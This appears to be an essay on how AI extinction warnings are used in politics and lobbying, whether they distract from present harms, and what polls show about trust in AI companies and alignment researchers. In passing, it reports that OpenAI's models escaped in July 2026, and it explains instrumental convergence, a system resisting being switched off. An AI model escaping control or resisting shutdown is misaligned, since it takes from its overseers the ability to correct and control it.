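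The AI Now Institute, a research group highly critical of the industry, reaches a similar view from a single case. It cites SB 1047 as an example of companies treating regulation as a barrier to innovation, and complains that large parts of the industry fought even a narrow bill. The licensing proposals of 2023 now look like an exception. Since then, the large developers other than Anthropic have put more effort into asking for lighter rules than for stricter ones, mostly using commercial arguments.

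### Safety research as a reason to wait

A company can also use its safety work to put off regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) takes its framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing networks such as KaZaA. The builders of those networks tried to design them so that copyright law was hard to apply. Wu called this avoidance, and contrasted it with change, which means trying to influence what the law will be.

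End-to-end encryption is one of Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance. A messaging company that cannot read its users' messages cannot hand them over when the police or a regulator demands them, which saves it the expense of dealing with many such requests. Users also get real privacy. Yew and Judge argue only that protective technologies can serve a second purpose that companies seldom mention.

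Yew and Judge's main example of change is evaluations, the tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities. Several leading developers have voluntary "if-then" safety policies, under which the company will add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. These policies work only if the tests are reliable, and the companies describe them as rigorous. But in 2023 OpenAI told the American government that the science of evaluating risks was "nascent". Amodei made the same point in his response to SB 1047, calling it "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge conclude that the companies present the tests as good enough to support self-regulation but too new to support a law. More research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific without bringing a law any closer.

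The two positions are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. Suppose a test for dangerous biological knowledge wrongly fails one safe model in ten. A company can tolerate that error by adding some safeguards it did not need, but a regulator that issued fines based on the test would punish some companies for nothing. A test that misses dangerous models is equally bad whether the system is voluntary or legal. The fact that the science is young is therefore a good reason to keep pass marks out of law, but it does little to justify leaving testing voluntary.

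Yew and Judge are more convincing about who pays for the science and who sees the results. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to finance the AI Safety Fund, which funds independent research on evaluations. The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but in early 2025 it often did not publish its findings, citing security and intellectual property. Yew and Judge compare this to the credit-rating agencies that banks paid to rate their own bonds. The comparison shows an incentive to be lenient, but they give no case of an evaluator hiding a danger to please a company. They also chose their examples to illustrate the mechanism, so the paper cannot show how often it operates.

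One of their examples had a clear result. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts many open-source systems. Google argued, without relying on a warning of catastrophe, that such software is critical to innovation, which is the argument Birhane and colleagues found most often.

Safety policy can fail in the opposite way, through strict rules that serve the powerful. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful companies can exploit them for economic or political advantage, which could lead to harms and injustices. His argument is philosophical and doesn't measure whether this has happened. Steel companies showed that the danger is real in other industries when they packed a fire-safety meeting in 1980. In AI, the experts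 Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about rules that are too weak, and the record since 2023 mostly supports them.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, makes a similar case to LeCun's by comparing AI companies with tobacco companies. In Kayser-Bril (2026), *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, he recalls that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a new strategy of talking about a far larger future danger, which makes present harms look small and the executives look like the only people able to handle the technology. He doubts that they planned this together, and thinks it more likely that they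 noticed how well the story worked.

The contrast with the tobacco industry is overstated. When OpenAI and Anthropic called the science of evaluation nascent, they were asking for more research before strict rules, much as cigarette companies had.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. He points out that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In a September 2023 speech, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed for a weaker AI Act.

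The order of events in Europe does not support him very well. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act three months after von der Leyen's speech. They kept its rules on uses such as hiring and education, and added duties for the most capable models because of systemic risk. The Commission did not propose loosening the Act until late 2025, when it argued for simpler rules. Birhane and colleagues complain that it had adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the law. Fear of catastrophe seems to have helped add rules, while ordinary complaints about red tape helped weaken them.

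The code of practice that the EU published in 2025 for makers of general-purpose models provides better evidence for the distraction argument. Companies that follow the code must always assess certain systemic risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who objected that successive drafts had weakened protections for human rights until they became optional. The AI Act's main rules against discrimination are in its section on high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those until at least December 2027. So for now, the EU has put its rules on catastrophic risks ahead of many of its rules on present harms. The distraction argument predicts this, although the Commission's stated reasons for the delay had little to do with extinction.

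*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept two days after Amodei's essay on pacing, argued that whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties. If the warnings were meant to distract opponents of data centres, they failed, since those opponents won almost every local vote in November. Lennard also raised the theory that the warnings are hype to attract investors, but acknowledged that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which counts against it.

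The argument is easier to assess in separate steps, which is how Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out. They reconstruct it from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on policy while they call for self-regulation.
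- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to design laws for future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from addressing real harms today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each claimed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people worry. Extra money could pay for work on both present and future problems. Executives are prominent in the debate, but many signatories of the 2023 statement had no company to protect.

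This is a good answer to the claim that extinction talk drives the AI boom. It is weaker as a general defence, because a lack of evidence that the warnings attracted investors does not show that they had no effect. ChatGPT and the warnings could both have contributed to the boom. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check the paper's reasoning themselves.

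The claim that politicians turn to future risks matters most for policy, and the evidence for it is mixed. The EU's code of practice supports it, but California's record does not, because Governor Newsom signed two laws protecting performers from digital copies in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. American states have also passed many rules on deepfakes and chatbots for children, which have little to do with extinction.

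### Testing distraction by experiment

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how catastrophe claims affect individual readers. Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat, some covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some covered its benefits. Participants then rated how much different risks worried them. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to report only convenient results.

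The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at one danger at a time.

The headline experiment is much weaker evidence about institutions. If a parliamentary committee can hold 20 hearings a year and gives five to superintelligence, only 15 remain for everything else, even if every member cares about discrimination as much as before. Newspapers have limited space and charities have limited money, and the experiment cannot show how editors or donors would divide them. It also measures the effect of reading a few headlines once, whereas people have now been hearing about extinction for more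 than three years. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

A better test would track how legislators and journalists spend their time before and after a prominent warning, and compare AI with subjects that had no such warning. Until someone does this, the fairest conclusion is that talk of extinction does not make the public care less about present harms, but that it may have lowered the priority given to those harms in at least one important European document.

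### Do extinction warnings win public support?

People who use catastrophe arguments for other aims presumably expect them to persuade. The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested this in a trial published in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to human relationships 38, while extinction came last with 14.

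These scores compare the messages with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which suggests that many people will do something about AI if asked. Signing takes only a few seconds, though, and because participants read a message just once, in one country, the study cannot show what years of campaigning would do. The Lab works partly for campaigners, and a funding proposal it posted on Manifund, a fundraising website for charitable projects, includes a workshop for them, so it had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

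*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly found, in a survey of 1,063 people, that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. The paper treats extinction as a serious risk and supports policies to prevent it, but it advises campaigners to talk about closer harms, including lost jobs and damage to mental health and relationships. It concludes that this would create the conditions for new regulation. The survey supports the advice about messages better than the prediction about laws, because support in a survey often fails to produce legislation.

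These results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi. A headline about extinction can make people more worried without giving them anything to do. Someone who objects to a data centre can go to a council meeting and may win, but a council doesn't have the power to keep superintelligence under control.

The results suggest that catastrophe arguments are a poor way to win public support for other policies. If Americans respond as the British participants did, Sanders chose the weakest available argument when he cited extinction in his data centre bill of March 2026, and environmental complaints would have been among the strongest. He probably lost few supporters by citing extinction, but he is unlikely to have gained many.

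Officials may respond differently from voters. ControlAI, a small campaign group, has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly by talking directly about extinction. Politicians are used to thinking about unlikely disasters, and a list of famous scientists like the one under the 2023 statement probably impresses them more than it impresses most voters, which fits what some of Wei and colleagues' experts said about status. Nobody has run a randomised trial on legislators, and a public endorsement is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that a large industry opposes. Still, a company that wants a waiver or a contract needs to convince only a few officials, so the low score in the British trial matters much less to it than to a campaigner who needs votes.

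The advice to lead with closer harms could produce the reverse kind of appropriation, in which campaigners who mainly fear extinction use people's worries about jobs or children to build support for rules on superintelligence. A campaign about chatbots and teenagers would not misuse parents' concern if it led to a law on that subject, but if the organisers then presented the parents' signatures as support for a cap on the size of new AI systems, they would be doing what Sanders did in March, with the arguments reversed. Those supporters might also leave the campaign once chatbots had age checks.

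## Has public trust in alignment research suffered?

People who hear about AI catastrophe mostly from companies seeking a waiver or politicians seeking a ban may come to distrust the researchers who study the danger. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because pollsters often ask about AI but rarely about the people who work on making it safe.

### What "trust in AI" means

Reports about trust in AI mix up belief in the danger, trust in AI systems, trust in AI companies and trust in alignment researchers. These can move in opposite directions. If a researcher at an AI company reports that its new model deceives users, readers who believe the report will trust the model less and may worry more about AI in general. They may also think worse of the company for building the model, or better of it for letting the researcher publish. But they will trust the researcher more, so "trust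 in AI" can fall because people believe alignment researchers.

Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) is an example of how trust in AI companies and products can be confused with trust in alignment research. It mainly measures whether people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing.

### Belief in the danger

Polls on AI and human extinction give very different results. In late 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to destroy humanity some day. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adults in the spring and found 45% very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Quinnipiac University's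 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, found the highest figure, with 73% concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

Much of the variation probably comes from the wording. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, as most homeowners are about fire, and the words "could potentially" make it easier to agree. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Some of the difference may be real, because YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) appeared in September, after OpenAI's models escaped in July. But a steady rise cannot explain why the figure was 53% in late 2025 but 27% the following June.

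Expecting extinction has little effect on what voters want politicians to work on. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% both expected extinction and named AI, while 25% expected extinction but did not name it. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of the rest, a difference that could be due to rounding. Some voters may not hold the belief very firmly, and others may think that nothing they do would help. Either explanation would fit the British trial in which the extinction message was the least effective at moving people to act.

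In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. In YouGov's spring survey, 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, while 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Alignment researchers who talk about keeping people in charge may therefore find a larger audience than those who talk about extinction.

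No known poll since September 2026 has measured whether people believe the companies' warnings. Someone who fears AI may have got that fear from Amodei, Hinton or a film.

### Trust in AI systems

Most Americans use AI without trusting it much. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 76% said they could trust information generated by AI "only some of the time" or "hardly ever". That was almost the same as in April 2025, although the share who used AI to research topics had risen from 37% to 51%. In a February survey for the Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 58% trusted AI not much or not at all.

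People's trust in AI depends on the task. In YouGov's spring survey, 47% of respondents trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. Alignment researchers would mostly share these doubts, so the figures aren't evidence that people distrust the researchers.

### Trust in AI companies

Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, nearly three in four thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

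The poll question closest to asking about safety and profit comes from a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News and YouGov, which asked whether AI companies were pursuing each of four aims (CBS News, 2026). Some 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they were trying to advance science and medicine (71%) and make tasks easier (68%), so most people evidently think the companies have mixed motives. Suspicion about power also underlies the charge of regulatory capture, but the poll did not mention warnings about catastrophe, so respondents could hold that suspicion without having heard of the dispute.

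Distrust of AI companies does not seem to have made people dismiss the danger. If 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival and 74% distrust the companies' leaders, at least 47% must hold both views. A person might reason that an untrustworthy company is the kind that would build something dangerous. The overlap counts against the simplest fear about appropriation, that people stop worrying about AI when they stop believing its executives. Even more people might have been worried, though, if they had trusted the executives.

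The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of respondents had little or no confidence that American companies could develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none that the government could regulate it effectively. People still seem to prefer public rules. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred safety standards led by the government to standards led by companies by 62% to 24%. AIPI campaigns on AI policy, so its figures need some caution, but it also published a result showing how much wording matters, in which support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when people could choose safety standards instead.

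### Trust in the researchers

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of trust in AI researchers. It surveyed a national panel of American adults about "AI scientists" in February 2024 (1,555 participants) and February 2025 (1,716 participants). Participants rated the scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities.

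AI scientists scored 2.99 for trustworthiness in the first year and 2.97 in the second. Scientists in general scored 3.60 and 3.56, and climate scientists had scored 3.62 in 2023. AI scientists scored higher on competence, at 3.55 and then 3.65. They scored lowest on unintended consequences, at 2.26 and then 2.33, which Walter and colleagues identify as the main reason for the negative view. The public seems to think AI scientists are competent but may be making something harmful.

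The study does not show that appropriation damaged trust. OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047 and Newsom's veto both came in the year between the surveys, but overall perceptions of AI scientists did not change significantly. Scores related to bias, which accusations of self-interest should lower, rose very slightly. But most people had probably never heard of SB 1047, and the second survey took place 19 months before Amodei's essay on pacing. There is also no survey from before the May 2023 extinction statement.

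A bigger problem is that "AI scientists" include both the people who build the models and the people who try to make them safe. Someone who fully believes the warnings might give AI scientists a low score for creating the danger and still trust alignment researchers a great deal. A low score may therefore be partly a result of successful warnings.

Other surveys suggest that public trust in alignment researchers depends partly on who employs them. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% of Americans trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, more than trusted Congress, state governments or the general public. The 13% figure for AI chief executives counts only people who trusted them "a lot", so the gap is smaller than the two numbers imply.

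Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) summarises a study by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science, based on a YouGov survey of 4,262 British adults. Of those surveyed, 63% gave scientists overall a trust rating of at least seven out of ten, but only 42% had high trust in government scientists and 34% in scientists at private companies. The last figure covers all private companies, including those that make medicines and food. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, so the British public would probably trust them less than university scientists even if nobody had misused a catastrophe argument.

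The King's College researchers concluded that trust depends less on how expert people think scientists are than on whether people feel scientists are on their side. An alignment researcher at a company people dislike may gain little trust by publishing excellent work.

### The study nobody has published

No known survey measures trust in alignment researchers specifically, let alone tracks it over time, and no known experiment gives people the same AI warning from different speakers to see how their trust changes. These two kinds of study would fill most of the gap.

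One possible study is an experiment in which, say, 4,800 people all read the same short warning about losing control of AI. The researchers would randomly attribute the warning to a university professor, an alignment researcher at an AI company, the company's chief executive or a scientist at a government institute. They would also vary the request at the end, so that a third of participants saw no request, a third a call for independent testing and a third a call for an antitrust exemption. Participants would then rate the danger, the speaker's honesty and their trust in alignment researchers generally.

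If using catastrophe arguments for other policy aims damages trust, people who read the request for an exemption should report less trust than people who read the request for testing. Each group would have 1,600 people, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Testing whether a self-serving request from a chief executive also damages trust in professors and government scientists would need a larger sample, because each combination of speaker and request would have only 400 readers, enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

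An experiment cannot show whether trust has changed among the wider public, so researchers would also need to survey the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania already does something similar. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 93% of the people interviewed in February and March took part again in June and July. The surveys asked about jobs, privacy and data centres but not about trust in companies or researchers. Adding a few questions about trust would let researchers compare answers before and after the next open letter or resignation. The questions would have to distinguish between researchers at universities, companies and government institutes, and describe the work in plain words. Few people know the term "alignment", and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*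 reports that Americans averaged 48% when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, no better than guessing.

Even a good panel survey would lack an early baseline, because nobody can now measure what Americans thought of alignment researchers before 2023, when most had never heard of them.

### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

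Lutnick complained of appropriation, but he did not accuse anyone of inventing the danger of extinction. The word "safety" had come to cover both dangerous abilities and the moderation of offensive or biased content, which many Republicans regard as censorship. The British change also dropped the issues most closely associated with present harms and kept the catastrophic ones. Under the distraction argument described earlier, this would count as a victory for the catastrophe warnings.

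Both bodies kept testing models for dangerous abilities, so governments had not stopped trusting the research. But the new names suggest that politicians thought "safety" had become a liability. Voters do not seem to agree, since 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development.

### Who pays the evaluators

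Support for independent standards makes doubts about evaluators more important. No known poll asks the public about evaluators who work inside AI companies or depend on the industry's money, the arrangements criticised by Karpf and by Yew and Judge. The British figures suggest that people would treat an evaluator inside a company much like any other company scientist.

Moving evaluators into government might not raise public trust as much as the evaluators' critics hope. British adults trusted government scientists only slightly more than company scientists, and two-thirds of Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively. Publishing methods and results that rival scientists can check would probably raise trust more.

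### Experts who disagree

AI experts disagree publicly about whether warnings of catastrophe are overstated. LeCun thinks that Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, are wrong about the risk of extinction. Readers who cannot judge the technical arguments may go by who stands to gain, which would make accusations of fear-mongering much more persuasive to them than to people who can check the research.

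In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off. The experts who worried least were the least familiar with such ideas.

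That pattern may arise because learning the arguments convinces people, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read them. Either way, experts seem to disagree mostly about how AI will behave, not about whether alignment researchers are honest. About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that most experts regard the field as a front for company interests.

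### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being faulted for communicating with the evaluator METR in the wrong way, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

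Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher who leaks them is not necessarily a whistleblower. But evaluators depend on employees who can speak to them freely, and the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The dispute could raise trust in some alignment researchers and lower it in others. Researchers who lose their jobs in a quarrel with their employer look more independent of it, as did former employees who gave up money to speak, while those who stay may look less independent because readers will wonder what they are not allowed to say. Readers who think a company punishes disclosure have good reason to discount its reassuring reports. They have much less reason to discount its alarming ones, since researchers under such pressure would be more likely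 to understate a danger than to exaggerate it.

None of the polls described here can show which effect was stronger, because they all came out before the announcement. The latest, an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, appeared the day before the announcement (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Other reasons for distrust

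Americans have many reasons to dislike AI and its makers that have nothing to do with catastrophe arguments. The best-documented is concern about jobs. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. It was 53% in September.

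The timing makes it hard to blame appropriation for the decline in public opinion. Sanders's data centre bill, Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause, the slowdown letter, the request for an antitrust exemption and the accusations of trying to shut out competitors all came at the very end of the decline or after it. This measure barely changed while those disputes were in the news. Sacks's attack on Anthropic in October 2025 did fall within the decline, but a quarrel on social media seems unlikely to have mattered more than the fear of losing work.

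Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024. So trust rose during the two years after the extinction statement and Altman's request for licences. The recent fall was largest among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, including shops and banks, so this is only indirect evidence about trust in AI developers.

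Worries about privacy and children may matter as much as worries about jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. These worries have a lot to do with how technology companies behaved before chatbots. No poll has separated the effect of that history from the effect of what AI companies have done since, but people who think social media companies sold their data and harmed their children have little reason to trust AI companies.

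Annenberg's survey also bears on Amodei's view that opposition to data centres is an outlet for anxiety about AI. In about four months, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%. Opposition can evidently grow quickly without any general loss of confidence in AI, which is easier to explain by the local complaints about water and electricity than by Amodei's theory.

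Party politics mainly affects who is suspicious. The Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and compared the results with those of a survey from late 2024. Democrats' confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. The presidency changed hands between the surveys, and the new administration championed the AI industry. If misuse of the warnings had caused the change, confidence should have fallen in both parties, unless Republicans had not noticed the misuse. The sample was not random, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be an accident.

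Opinions of the danger itself may now be dividing in the same way. YouGov reported in September that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Walter and colleagues had found little sign of this in February 2025, when liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the five-point scale, compared with a gap of 1.32 points for climate scientists. Dror Walter, the lead author, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not prove that a large divide has opened since.

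Appropriation may eventually harm alignment research through party loyalty. A voter who hears about extinction mostly from Sanders, or hears mostly from Trump that it is a hoax, can form an opinion of the researchers without reading their work. Climate scientists kept the trust of the American public as a whole but lost that of many conservatives, and the same could happen to alignment researchers. They may be able to reduce this risk by working with officials from both parties and declining to endorse measures unrelated to their research. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that AI is not yet a polarised issue, although the parties already differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.
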